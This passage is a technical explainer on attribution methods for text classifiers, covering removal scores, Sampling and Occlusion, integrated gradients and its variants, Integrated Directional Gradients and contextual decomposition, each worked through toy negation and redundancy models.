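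The training also changed how good explanations appeared to be. Comprehensiveness, a common test, measures how far the model's confidence falls when the words an explanation selects are removed. For explanations found by random search, this drop shrank on every dataset for which Hase and colleagues print results, by as much as 24.16 points. They conclude that ordinary models look easier to explain partly because damaged input easily pushes their confidence to 0 or 1.

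This remedy doesn't fully solve the problem of predictable words. An ideal classifier trained on randomly masked texts would output the probability of each class given the visible words. This probability equals the average of its outputs over everything the hidden words could have been, weighted by likelihood, which is what input marginalization calculates. "Hot" would again score near zero, but the classifier itself would now be inferring the missing word, so the low score would at least reflect the classifier's own behavior.

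### Building removal into the model

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this training to any amount of removal. In half of each batch, they mask a random share of each text, between 0 and 100 per cent, and they leave the other half of the batch intact. They also use a statistical test to check whether the model's internal values on a masked text resemble those on masked validation texts. After this training, removal methods were consistently more faithful in their experiments.

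*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains a network to select a small part of its input as an explanation and to keep its prediction the same when the rest changes. The rest can take fixed baseline values, values sampled from a distribution, or values that an adversarial search picks to change the prediction. The developer still has to choose what replaces the missing features, but does so before training.

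With large language models, masking can start in pretraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that learns to reconstruct texts in which anything from none to all of the tokens are masked. Its removal scores use the mask token as the replacement, which is normal input for this model. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are within about 10 per cent of those of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Most language models learn only to predict the next token, so they have no trained marker for a missing word.

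People who can't retrain a model can try to correct its outputs. Sridhar and colleagues multiply the logits by a matrix and add a constant to each, with both chosen so that the corrected prediction on an input with parts removed matches the model's original prediction on the intact input. They tested this on images, tables and medical exam questions, using Llama-3.1-8B for the questions, and report that the correction often reduced missingness bias at least as much as retraining did.

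That corrects the overall lean toward a class, which is not enough for leave-one-out scores. In a classifier with a single logit z, the corrected logit is az + b. Subtracting one corrected logit from another cancels b, so the correction only multiplies every leave-one-out score by a. If a is positive, the words keep their order, and a comma that outranked an adjective before the correction still outranks it afterwards.

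### Varying the surroundings

All of these methods keep the rest of the text fixed, so a phrase's score is specific to one sentence. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) wanted to show what happens when phrases combine. This required a measure of each phrase's importance on its own, which a score that depends on the surrounding words can't provide.

They define the N-context independent importance of a phrase as the effect of masking it, averaged over the possible wordings of the N words around it:

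importance of phrase p = average over contexts c of [f(p, with c around it) − f(p masked, with c around it)]

Words more than N words away from the phrase stay as they are. If N is large enough to cover the whole text, the average covers every text that could contain the phrase. Real contexts could come from the training data, but many phrases occur there only once or not at all, so Jin and colleagues sample contexts from a language model.

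Their Sampling and Occlusion algorithm (SOC) works as follows:

1. Train a language model on the classifier's training texts.
2. Blank out the N words next to the phrase.
3. Sample K sets of words to fill the blanks, given the phrase and the rest of the text.
4. For each sample, run the classifier once with the phrase in place and once with padding instead of the phrase, and subtract.
5. Average the K differences.

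Jin and colleagues used N = 10 and K = 20, which takes 40 passes through the classifier per phrase. Scoring all 210 phrases of a 20-word sentence would take 8,400 passes, compared with 211 for plain removal. They found that increasing N helped at first and then stopped helping, which fits their assumption that words mostly interact with their neighbours. They applied the same sampling to contextual decomposition in a second algorithm, SCD.

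SOC samples the words around a phrase but still replaces the phrase itself with padding, so the out-of-distribution problem remains. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this for long phrases. SOC could also sample replacements for the phrase, but Jin and colleagues found no evidence that this improves the scores.

Using the model's output on the phrase alone as the score also removes the influence of context, and it takes much less computation. Jin and colleagues showed that this can fail by training an LSTM on normal reviews plus isolated words with reversed labels. The new model was as accurate on whole sentences as the original, but the correlation between its scores for isolated words and the weights of a simple word-counting classifier fell from 0.68 to −0.38. For SOC scores, the correlation stayed above 0.60.

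### What a context-independent score means

In the negation model, f = 2g − 3ng, "good" adds 2 after a neutral word and subtracts 1 after "not". If the language model puts "not" before "good" in 10 per cent of samples and a neutral word in the rest, the score of "good" is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. Its removal score in the actual sentence, "not good", is −1. The whole phrase scores −1 whether or not the context is sampled, because the model's output depends on no other words.

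SOC scores the word as positive and the negative phrase containing it as negative, while plain removal scores both −1. The Shapley value of "good" is 0.5 because it weights the cases with and without "not" equally, whereas SOC weights them by how often the language model produces them.

Sampling also helps with redundancy. In the redundancy model, f = a + b − ab, each synonym has a removal score of 0. If the language model puts a synonym next to "excellent" in only 10 per cent of samples, "excellent" scores 0.9. But repeated praise more than N words away stays in place and can still hide the effect. For such texts, Jin and colleagues suggest using Shapley values instead of plain removal inside SOC.

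Varying the context makes SOC's scores less faithful to the prediction being explained. Someone asking why this review was classified as negative would see that SOC gives "good" a contribution of 1.7, even though deleting "good" would raise the output from −1 to 0. Jin and colleagues accept that they are treating the explanation of one prediction as a problem about the model's general behaviour.

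The score also depends on the language model. If "not" appears in a fraction q of the samples, "good" scores 2 − 3q, which is negative when q exceeds two thirds. Because the sampler uses the more distant words, the same phrase can score differently in a negative review and a positive one. Only a very large N would remove that difference.

Developers sometimes want to know how a model behaves in general. Kennedy and colleagues (2020) used SOC on hate-speech classifiers that reacted to the names of social groups, such as "gay" or "black", regardless of the rest of the post. They penalised the SOC scores of those words during training so that the classifiers would rely more on context.

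## How do gradient methods score words, and can the scores be summed over a phrase?

Gradient methods leave the text unchanged and use the gradient of the output with respect to the word embeddings, which backpropagation computes for every word at once. The simplest version, gradient times input, multiplies each input number by its gradient. In a linear model the gradient of a feature is its weight, so its score is its weight times its value, as in the film review with six features.

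### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

In the redundancy model, f = a + b − ab, the gradient is 1 − b with respect to a and 1 − a with respect to b. Both gradients are 0 when both synonyms are present, so gradient times input gives each word a score of 0, although together they raise the output from 0 to 1.

In the negation model, f = 2g − 3ng, the gradient is −3g for "not" and 2 − 3n for "good", which gives scores of −3 and −1. All four numbers match the leave-one-out scores because the toy models are linear in each word when the other is held fixed, so the slope at the input equals the effect of removing the word.

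In a real network, the slope can change between a word's absence and its presence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, x = 0. Potts (2022) ran this example in a notebook for a Stanford course and got 0 from gradient times input and 1 from integrated gradients.

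### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) avoid the problem by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input. Let x be the input and x′ the baseline. The point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input as α goes from 0 to 1. The score of input number i is

IG of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [gradient of f with respect to xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

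The integral in integrated gradients (IG) is the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. IG is therefore gradient times input with the gradient replaced by this average and the input replaced by its difference from the baseline.

In the toy models, both words have a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, so both have the value α along the line. In the negation model, the gradient for "not" is −3α, which averages −1.5, and the gradient for "good" is 2 − 3α, which averages 0.5. These averages are the words' scores, and they sum to −1, the model's output for "not good". In the redundancy model, each gradient is 1 − α, which averages 0.5, so each synonym scores 0.5.

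IG scores satisfy completeness in general, meaning that they sum to the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline. Each small step along the line from the baseline to the input changes the output by the sum, over all input numbers, of the gradient with respect to that number times the change in it. Adding up the steps gives the total difference, and each input number's IG score is its share of that total.

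These are also the Shapley values of the toy models, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first input is the smaller one along the entire line from baseline to input, so IG gives it all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

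A program can't calculate the integral exactly for a neural network, so it averages the gradient at m evenly spaced points. For the redundancy model, 10 points give each synonym 0.45, for a sum of 0.90 instead of 1, and 20 points give each 0.475, for a sum of 0.95. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the sum within 5 per cent of the right total, though an LSTM translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off. Long texts need no more points than short ones unless the network is less regular there.

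### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG from axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would separate a bad attribution method from a bad model or an unnatural test input. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Gradient times input violates this axiom in the saturation example. Any complete method satisfies it, since the only feature that differs must receive the whole difference in output.

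Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires a method to give the same scores to two networks that produce the same output on every input. For example, one network might subtract 1 from its first input before a ReLU and another after it, with a final ReLU that makes their outputs identical. For the inputs 3 and 1, IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass scores backwards layer by layer and give the two networks different scores.

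These properties do not single out the straight line, since other paths from the baseline to the input also produce complete scores. The Shapley value, for example, averages over the paths that switch on one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It proves four replacements, each showing that IG is the only method in a certain class to satisfy a particular set of axioms.

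None of these axioms covers interactions between words, which Sundararajan and colleagues say they have not addressed. IG scores, like Shapley values, are the same for the redundancy model as for one that adds 0.5 for each synonym.

### From embedding numbers to words

A word enters the network as an embedding of several hundred numbers, and IG scores each number. The word's score is the sum of these scores, with signs kept. If a word had only two embedding numbers, with scores of 3 and −2, its score would be 1.

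Other ways of combining the numbers lose information. The length of the vector (3, −2), about 3.6, measures the size of the contributions but not their net direction. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) takes the absolute value of each token's signed sum to compare the shares of the total that come from an image and from text. The absolute values are enough for that comparison, but they don't show whether a word raised or lowered the output.

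IG with a signed sum can pick out the words that trigger a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question asks for. As expected, "how many" scored highly for numerical answers. But "charles" also scored highly for yes/no answers, which exposed an accidental pattern the classifier had learned from its data.

### The choice of baseline

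Because of completeness, the scores account only for the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline whose output is near zero. For text, they use all-zero embeddings. No real text corresponds to that input, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero vector is a natural limit.

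Padding and mask tokens are common alternative baselines. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding token's embedding is untrained and may happen to lie close to a meaningful word's. BERT learns its mask embedding by filling gaps left by all sorts of words, so that embedding should favour none of them. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured a model's output on each baseline. For 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 with masks and 0.80 with padding, and for 100 tokens it was 0.07 and 1.12. If a 25-token review had an output of 3, the word scores would have to add up to 2.95 with the mask baseline and 2.20 with the padding baseline.

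However, an output near zero doesn't prove that the model treats the baseline as an absence of information. A fine-tuned classifier has normally not been trained on texts made only of masks, so Hase and colleagues' objection to removal scores applies here too.

Tokens that mark the start and end of a text need separate treatment. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps them the same in the baseline and the input, so their scores are zero and the scores of the text's own words add up to the whole difference in the model's output between the two.

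Generative models usually have no mask token, so *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the embedding of the end-of-text token as the IG baseline. Madsen and colleagues can use the mask token as the baseline for Steerling-8B because it was pretrained on masked texts, so both ends of the path are inputs that occurred in its training. The points in between are still blends of the mask and word embeddings, which did not occur in training.

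### Points that match no word

The same problem affects every straight path through embedding space. The point halfway between the baseline and the embedding of "good" may not correspond to any word, so IG averages gradients at inputs that the network was not trained on.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes close to real words. Their method, DIG, starts at the word and repeatedly picks an "anchor" from the nearest words in the vocabulary. To keep the path from doubling back, DIG replaces any number in the anchor's embedding that doesn't lie between the word's value and the baseline's. Suppose the word is (4, 4), the baseline is (0, 0), the anchor is (3, 5) and the path has four steps. DIG keeps the 3 and replaces the 5 with 4 − 4/4 = 3, one step down from the word, so the next point is (3, 3). This adjustment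 moves the point away from the anchor, so the path passes near real words but not necessarily through them.

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on three transformers and three sets of film reviews, and it beat IG in eight of the nine combinations. But on the longer IMDB reviews, most of the gain remained when they picked anchors at random from the entire vocabulary. IG scored −0.446, random anchors −0.834 and the best version of DIG −0.878, where lower is better. Choosing a nearby word evidently mattered less than the argument for DIG suggests.

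A path can also pass near a real word at every position and still produce a meaningless sentence. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) describes an equivalent problem in genetic data, where DIG may produce a genotype that nobody in the data carries, even though each variant is plausible.

Sinha Roy and Kundu's variant, UDIG, marks evenly spaced points on the straight line, then picks an anchor near each of them. It also switches the baseline from padding to masks. The table compares the methods on one model, DistilBERT, fine-tuned on single sentences from film reviews. The comprehensiveness test here hides the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores.

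| Source | Method | Baseline | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and Ren | IG | Padding | 0.248 |
| Sanyal and Ren | DIG | Padding | 0.310 |
| Sinha Roy and Kundu | UDIG | Mask | 0.389 |
| Enguehard | DIG | Mask | 0.384 |
| Enguehard | IG | Mask | 0.445 |
| Enguehard | Sequential IG | Mask | 0.473 |

The largest improvement comes from the baseline. With masks, plain IG scored higher than DIG on comprehensiveness in all nine of Enguehard's model and dataset combinations. The rows come from three papers whose tests may hide words differently, but Enguehard also compared the two baselines directly and found that masks greatly improved IG. Sinha Roy and Kundu compared UDIG with versions of IG and DIG that used padding, so their gains may come more from the mask than from the path.

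Bent paths can also make summed scores less reliable. Completeness holds exactly only for the integral, and the approximation can be poor when a path jumps between anchors. Sanyal and Ren reported an error of 1.9 to 4.9 per cent for DIG with DistilBERT on the sentence dataset, depending on how many extra points they inserted into the path. With the same model and dataset, Sinha Roy and Kundu found a median error of 33 per cent for DIG and 25 per cent for UDIG. For BERT on IMDB, the errors were 110 per cent for DIG and 15 per cent for UDIG. With errors this large, the sum of a phrase's word scores could be far from the phrase's share of the output.

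### Sequential IG is leave-one-out

Enguehard's own method, sequential IG, handles meaningless sentences differently. It still uses a straight path, but moves only one word at a time from the mask embedding to its real embedding. The other words stay unchanged, so most of the sentence is real at every point on the path.

Enguehard notes that the scores are complete for each word separately, meaning that the scores for the numbers in word i's embedding add up to f(x) − f(x with word i masked). This sum is the leave-one-out score with the mask token as the replacement. Enguehard then divides all the scores in a text by the same number, which does not change their order.

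For each word, sequential IG approximates a score that two forward passes would give exactly. For a sentence of 25 words with 50 points per path, it needs 1,250 gradient calculations, while leave-one-out needs 26 forward passes. Enguehard reports that sequential IG took about five days to process 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT. Reducing the number of points to 10 lowered comprehensiveness from 0.392 to 0.373 for BERT on the sentence dataset. Direct removal would avoid this loss because it has no integral to approximate.

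The gains of sequential IG, which had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations, are therefore evidence that masking words one at a time beats IG on tests that also hide words. The method also shares leave-one-out's weaknesses on negation and redundancy.

### Newer variants

Researchers continue to propose other paths, baselines and weightings. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys many of them, including expected gradients, which averages over baselines drawn from real data. Many variants come from image recognition and may not work on text.

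*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a method that splits the difference between the input and the baseline into components and adds the largest first. In an image, this brings in the broad outlines before the details. Adding the components strictly in that order did worse than plain integrated gradients (IG) on three of four combinations of sentiment model and dataset. The results approached those of IG only when the path from baseline to input was nearly straight. The largest components of a matrix of word embeddings don't generally correspond to the broad meaning of a text.

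In the fourth combination, BERT-large on IMDB, gradient times input had a faithfulness score of 0.195 and IG 0.162, so integrating does not always help. Results for large language models are mixed too. *GrAInS* (2025) found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried for steering language models and vision-language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each token by the length of its gradient at the input, which requires one backward pass. Two versions of this method beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, a length has no sign, and a saturated output would still produce scores near zero.

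### Adding up a phrase

Summing the IG scores of the words in a phrase works like summing the scores of the embedding numbers within a word. Both sums add up what a group of input numbers contributes along one path. The phrase scores therefore add up to the output minus the baseline's output, however the text is divided into phrases. One IG calculation gives the additive scores of all 210 phrases in a 20-word sentence.

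Potts applied IG to a simple neural classifier that ignores word order and common words such as "for" and "the". The classifier wrongly labelled the neutral sentence "No one goes unindicted here, which is probably for the best" as positive. The word "best" scored 0.434 and "probably" 0.033, so the phrase "probably for the best" scores 0.467, about 90 per cent of the sentence's total of 0.521.

The sum is also correct for phrases whose meaning reverses that of their words. Suppose a model scores "never" alone as −1, "boring" alone as −2 and "never boring" as 3. The interaction is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, and IG gives half of it to each word, so "never" gets −1 + 3 = 2 and "boring" gets −2 + 3 = 1. These add up to the correct phrase score of 3, but a reader who saw only the word scores would conclude that the model treats "boring" as positive.

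Summing becomes a problem when a phrase interacts with words outside it. If we add the neutral word "acting" to the negation model's text, it becomes "not good acting" and the output is still f = 2g − 3ng. The phrase "good acting" has an additive score of 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. It would score 2 on its own, and −1 if scored by removing it from the full text. The additive score is halfway between these values because it includes half of the interaction between "not" and "good". For "not good", the sum is −1, which is correct because both interacting words are inside the phrase.

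IG divides an interaction among more than two words proportionally. If three words matter only in combination, and the model multiplies their values, IG gives each word a third of the effect. A phrase that contains two of them gets two thirds, although it would have no effect without the third word. An additive score is therefore the phrase's share of the output in this text, and part of that share may depend on the surrounding words.

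Longer phrases can also get high totals from many small scores. Dhara and Sheth (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that IG spread its scores over more words than SHAP did in a toxicity classifier. For one harmless comment, the three highest scores went to "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195) and "to" (0.165). *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores over whole sentences, which removes the advantage of length but also loses completeness. An average of −0.5 for "not good" would become −0.33 if "acting" were added to the phrase, even though "acting" has no effect.

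Some programs also rescale word scores before displaying them. Dividing every score by the same positive number does not affect comparisons between phrases. Potts's code for a RoBERTa classifier first subtracts the average score, which is fine for colouring words but not for adding up their scores. In the negation model the average is −0.5, so the scores of −1.5 and 0.5 become −1 and 1, and "not good" would get 0 instead of −1.

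### Integrated Directional Gradients

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021) designed *Integrated Directional Gradients* (IDG) to score groups of words directly. IDG takes its groups from a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases, then smaller phrases, and eventually words. Below the words, the tree continues to word pieces and the individual numbers in their embeddings.

For each group S, IDG works as follows:

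1. Form the difference vector z, which contains the input minus the baseline for the members of S and zeros everywhere else.
2. Measure the slope of the output in the direction of z, known as the directional derivative. This is the gradient multiplied by z, number by number, then summed and divided by the length of z.
3. Average the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The result is IDG(S).
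4. Drop the sign and divide by the total of these sizes over all groups in the tree. This gives the group's "dividend", and all the dividends add up to 1.
5. Add the dividends of S and every smaller group inside it. This sum is the group's value.

Sikdar and colleagues describe the dividend of a group as a measure of the importance of its interaction. The definitions lead to a different reading. The length of z is the same at every point on the line, so it can move outside the average. What remains is the gradient times the distance from the baseline, averaged along the line and summed over the members of S, which is the sum of their IG scores:

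IDG(S) = (sum of the IG scores of the members of S) / (length of z)

This is the additive score divided by the length of z, so it has the same sign and no separate term for interaction. For example, the words do not interact in the model f = x₁ + x₂. With an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), each word has an IG score of 1 and the length of z is √2, so the pair still scores 2/√2, or about 1.41.

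The next table applies all five steps to this model and the two toy models, with one input number per word.

| Model | Interaction | Dividend of first word | Dividend of second word | Dividend of pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: f = x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.414 |
| Redundancy: f = a + b − ab | −1 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.414 |
| Negation: f = 2g − 3ng | −3 | 0.554 | 0.185 | 0.261 |

The additive and redundancy models get identical dividends, and the pair with the strongest interaction gets the smallest one. To detect interactions from gradients, a method has to measure how one word's gradient changes as another word changes, as Integrated Hessians does.

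With real embeddings, phrases have dividends close to zero. In Sikdar and colleagues' example, "Frenetic but not really funny," the words "not", "really" and "funny" have values of 0.165, 0.099 and 0.189, which add up to 0.453, while the phrase "not really funny" has a value of 0.454. No other phrase in the sentence exceeds the sum of its parts by more than about 0.001. The sentence has eight word pieces with 768 embedding numbers each, and each of these 6,144 numbers is a group with its own dividend. Together, these dividends make up nearly the whole total.

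IDG values are never negative, and a phrase never has a lower value than a word inside it. Sikdar and colleagues treat these properties as axioms because they hold that importance has no direction and that cooperation between features cannot reduce it. They colour each phrase for or against the predicted class by the sign of IDG(S), which is the sign of the phrase's summed IG scores. The phrase's value only shows how much gradient it contains.

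These definitions violate one of Sikdar and colleagues' eight axioms, which requires that a feature the model ignores add nothing to a group's value. If f = x₁, so that the model ignores the second feature, and the input and baseline are the same as before, the first feature has a value of 0.586 but the pair has a value of 1, because the pair receives its own dividend. IDG's path from the baseline also passes through the same blended embeddings as IG's, although Sikdar and colleagues credit IDG with avoiding inputs unlike the training data.

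They illustrate the method with reviews but choose not to test it numerically, for much the same reason that Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms. *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients* (Ballestero Ribó, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Barcelona, does test it numerically. The thesis defines IDG with the same equations, so it also divides by the length of z. It applies the method, with zero embeddings as the baseline, to a BERT classifier that detects hate speech with 90.3 per cent accuracy.

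For single words, IDG agreed best with the words that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.81 against 0.77 for SHAP and 0.75 for IG. But it was the least faithful to the model, with a comprehensiveness of 0.08 against 0.13 for SHAP and 0.10 for IG, averaged over all thresholds for removing high-scoring words.

For phrases, the comprehensiveness of IDG rose to 0.13, which Ballestero Ribó takes as a sign that IDG captures dependencies that word scores miss. But removing a phrase deletes more text than removing a word, so the model's confidence should fall further with any method. To offset this, the thesis gives less weight to levels of the tree with long phrases. It did not score phrases with any other method, so there is no evidence that IDG does better than adding up the IG scores, which require the same gradients.

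## How does contextual decomposition separate a phrase from its context?

Contextual decomposition (CD) runs the network on the intact text and splits every internal value into the sum of β, the part due to a chosen phrase, and γ, the rest. It splits the logit in the same way, and the logit's β is the phrase's score. CD requires neither a substitute for missing words nor a path from a baseline.

This would be easy in a linear network, because each layer could apply its weights to β and γ separately. Three features of real networks make it harder. Activation functions, such as the sigmoid, are nonlinear, so applying one to β + γ doesn't generally give the same result as applying it to each and adding the results. Some steps multiply two values that both depend on several words. Networks also add biases, which are constants that don't depend on the text.

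### One step of an LSTM

At each word, an LSTM updates its memory and computes a state from it:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

state = output gate × tanh(new memory)

Each gate is the sigmoid of a sum of three terms, one from the current word, one from the previous state and a bias. The new content is the tanh of a sum of the same three kinds of term, so its values lie between −1 and 1. After the last word, the classifier multiplies the state by a weight matrix W to get the logits.

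Murdoch and colleagues split both the memory and the state into β and γ, which start at zero. The previous state then supplies two terms to each gate, one from β and one from γ, so each gate has four terms. At each word, CD takes four steps:

1. Divide the value of the forget gate, the input gate and the new content among their four terms.
2. Multiply out the two products in the memory equation.
3. Assign each of the resulting small products to β or γ.
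4. Divide the tanh of the new memory between β and γ, and multiply both parts by the output gate.

The sigmoid of a sum is not the sum of the sigmoids, so the contribution of a term in step 1 depends on which terms come before it. CD averages over the possible orders, as the Shapley value does for words. For two terms under tanh, the result is

contribution of y₁ = ½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

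Four terms have only 24 orders, so a program can compute the average exactly. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always put the bias first, which leaves six orders.

Suppose that a phrase and a later word each add 2 to the input of a forget gate with a bias of 0. The gate's value is then σ(4) = 0.982. Contextual decomposition counts the bias first, and its contribution is σ(0) = 0.5. The phrase adds 0.381 if counted next and 0.101 if counted after the later word, so its contribution is the average, 0.241. The later word's contribution is also 0.241.

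In step 3, a product goes to β if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias. All other products go to γ, including the product of two biases. A factor from the current word counts as coming from the phrase only if that word is in the phrase.

If the old memory holds a value of 1 from the phrase, the forget gate keeps 0.982 of it. The bias and the phrase account for 0.741 of the gate's value, so that much stays in β. The other 0.241 goes to γ because it depends on the later word's contribution to the gate, even though the content came from the phrase.

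Murdoch and colleagues don't split the output gate in step 4, because doing so didn't improve their results. After the last word, the phrase's score for each class is Wβ. They interpret this score like a logistic regression coefficient, because W multiplies the final state the way logistic regression weights multiply features. β is a list of numbers, so it can also serve as an embedding for comparing phrases. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails".

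### The toy models under CD

The negation model, f = 2g − 3ng, contains a product but no activation function or bias, so only the product rule matters. To score "good", CD puts g in β and n in γ. The term 2g involves only "good", so it goes to β, while −3ng also involves "not", so it goes to γ. "Good" therefore scores 2. When CD scores "not", both terms go to γ because they involve "good", and the score is 0. When it scores "not good", both terms go to β.

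| Phrase scored | β (its score) | γ | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "good" | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| "not good" | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Each score here is the effect of the word or phrase on its own. In the redundancy model, f = a + b − ab, each synonym scores 1 and so does the pair, so neither synonym lowers the other's score. The word scores don't satisfy completeness, because CD leaves the interaction out of both. For each phrase, however, β and γ add up to the output.

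CD therefore scores the positive word "good" separately from the negative phrase that contains it. The leave-one-out and IG scores of "good" (−1 and 0.5) both include some of the effect of "not".

### Which products belong to the phrase?

The original rule sends every mixed product to γ. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) introduces generalised contextual decomposition (GCD), which lets the user choose a different rule. GCD groups the current word with either the phrase or its context, so each gate has three sources: phrase, context and bias. Multiplying out the memory equation then gives 15 products, of which the original rule sends 5 to β.

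Jumelet and colleagues object mainly to how the original rule handles sentences like "The keys on the table are". The verb has to be plural because of "keys", but the words in between help determine when the LSTM uses that information. Under the original rule, any information those words let through goes to γ. They instead assign a product to β if the phrase supplies the content and the context only controls the gate. In the forget-gate example above, β would then keep 0.982 instead of 0.741. If the phrase controls the gate and the context supplies the content, the product still goes to γ.

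This can change the sign of a score. Suppose an LSTM computes the product in the negation model with "not" controlling a gate and "good" supplying the content. GCD then gives the −3 to "good", whose score falls from 2 to −1. If the words swapped roles, "not" would get the −3 and "good" would keep its 2.

Jumelet and colleagues also object to putting the bias first, because this makes the bias's contribution independent of the size of the other terms and tends to inflate it. They tested an LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia on simple sentences with a singular subject, computing the verb's logits from the subject's β alone, without any products that involve biases. The singular form scored higher than the plural in 7.7 per cent of sentences with the bias first. Using all orders raised this to 69.7 per cent, or 86.3 per cent without the output layer's bias. The network and sentences were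 the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the explanation method.

With either set of orders, the main finding was that the LSTM treats the singular as a default and needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural verb. In sentences like "The boys near the car greet", its normal accuracy was 92.0 per cent, and using only the subject's β raised this to 100 per cent. When β contained the biases instead of the subject, the singular form always scored higher.

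The LSTM's defaults don't simply follow word frequency. It defaulted to singular verbs, although the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common in the training text. It also defaulted to "he" over "she", and "he" was the more common word. A method that divides the whole output among the words would have to attribute these defaults to words, even though the defaults come from the network's weights.

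### Rules for other networks

CD also works on networks other than LSTMs. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, treat a network as a chain of layers and give each type of layer its own decomposition rule. Each layer receives a β and a γ and produces a new pair that adds up to its normal output.

A layer of weights W multiplies β and γ separately. It then divides its bias b between them in proportion to their sizes:

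new β = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

For a ReLU, the new β is ReLU(β), and γ gets the rest of the output, ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β).

Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several values. The rule selects the value with the largest total, β + γ, and keeps its β and γ. Suppose one value has a β of 3 and a γ of −2, and another has a β of 1 and a γ of 4. The totals are 1 and 5, so the rule selects the second value and the new β is 1, although the first value had the larger β.

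Singh and colleagues first tried to extend the averaging rule of the original CD. On a deep image classifier, that rule gave extremely high scores to regions that should not have affected the decision. The new ReLU rule largely prevented this, and dividing the biases made the heat maps less noisy. On their smaller networks for film reviews and handwritten digits, the changes made little difference. The main support for the new rules is therefore that heat maps of photographs look more sensible, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

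The ReLU rule also makes CD similar to the simpler method of replacing every word outside the phrase with a zero vector. In a network made only of weights and ReLUs, without biases, β at every layer is exactly what the network would compute after that replacement. The score would then be the model's output for the phrase alone, and CD would have the same problem with unusual inputs as removal by zero vectors. Biases and max-pooling make the two methods differ. Singh and colleagues compared them on an image classifier and found similar results in the early layers but clear differences in later ones.

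### Building a tree of phrases

A CD score takes about as much computation as one pass through the network, so scoring all 210 phrases of a 20-word sentence is affordable. Reading 210 scores is less practical. Singh and colleagues therefore designed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which selects phrases and arranges them in a tree:

1. Score every word with CD and place the words in a queue, highest score first.
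2. Take the top group from the queue, along with any others that score nearly as high, and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word to form new candidates.
4. Give each candidate a priority, which is its CD score minus the score of the group it extends, and place it in the queue.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tree includes every word.

Singh and colleagues illustrate ACD with "not very good". "Very" joins "good" to form a strongly positive phrase, and then "not" turns the whole phrase negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "good" scores 2, "very good" 3 and "not very good" −2. Extending "good" to "very good" has a priority of 1, and adding "not" has a priority of −5. The tree shows that "very" strengthens "good" and that "not" reverses the result, which a reader could not see from a list of three word scores.

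*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) describes this as ranking candidates by interaction. However, the algorithm subtracts only the score of the group it extends, so the priority also includes the new word's own effect. If a word always adds 1 to the output and interacts with no other word, every phrase that gains it still has a priority of 1.

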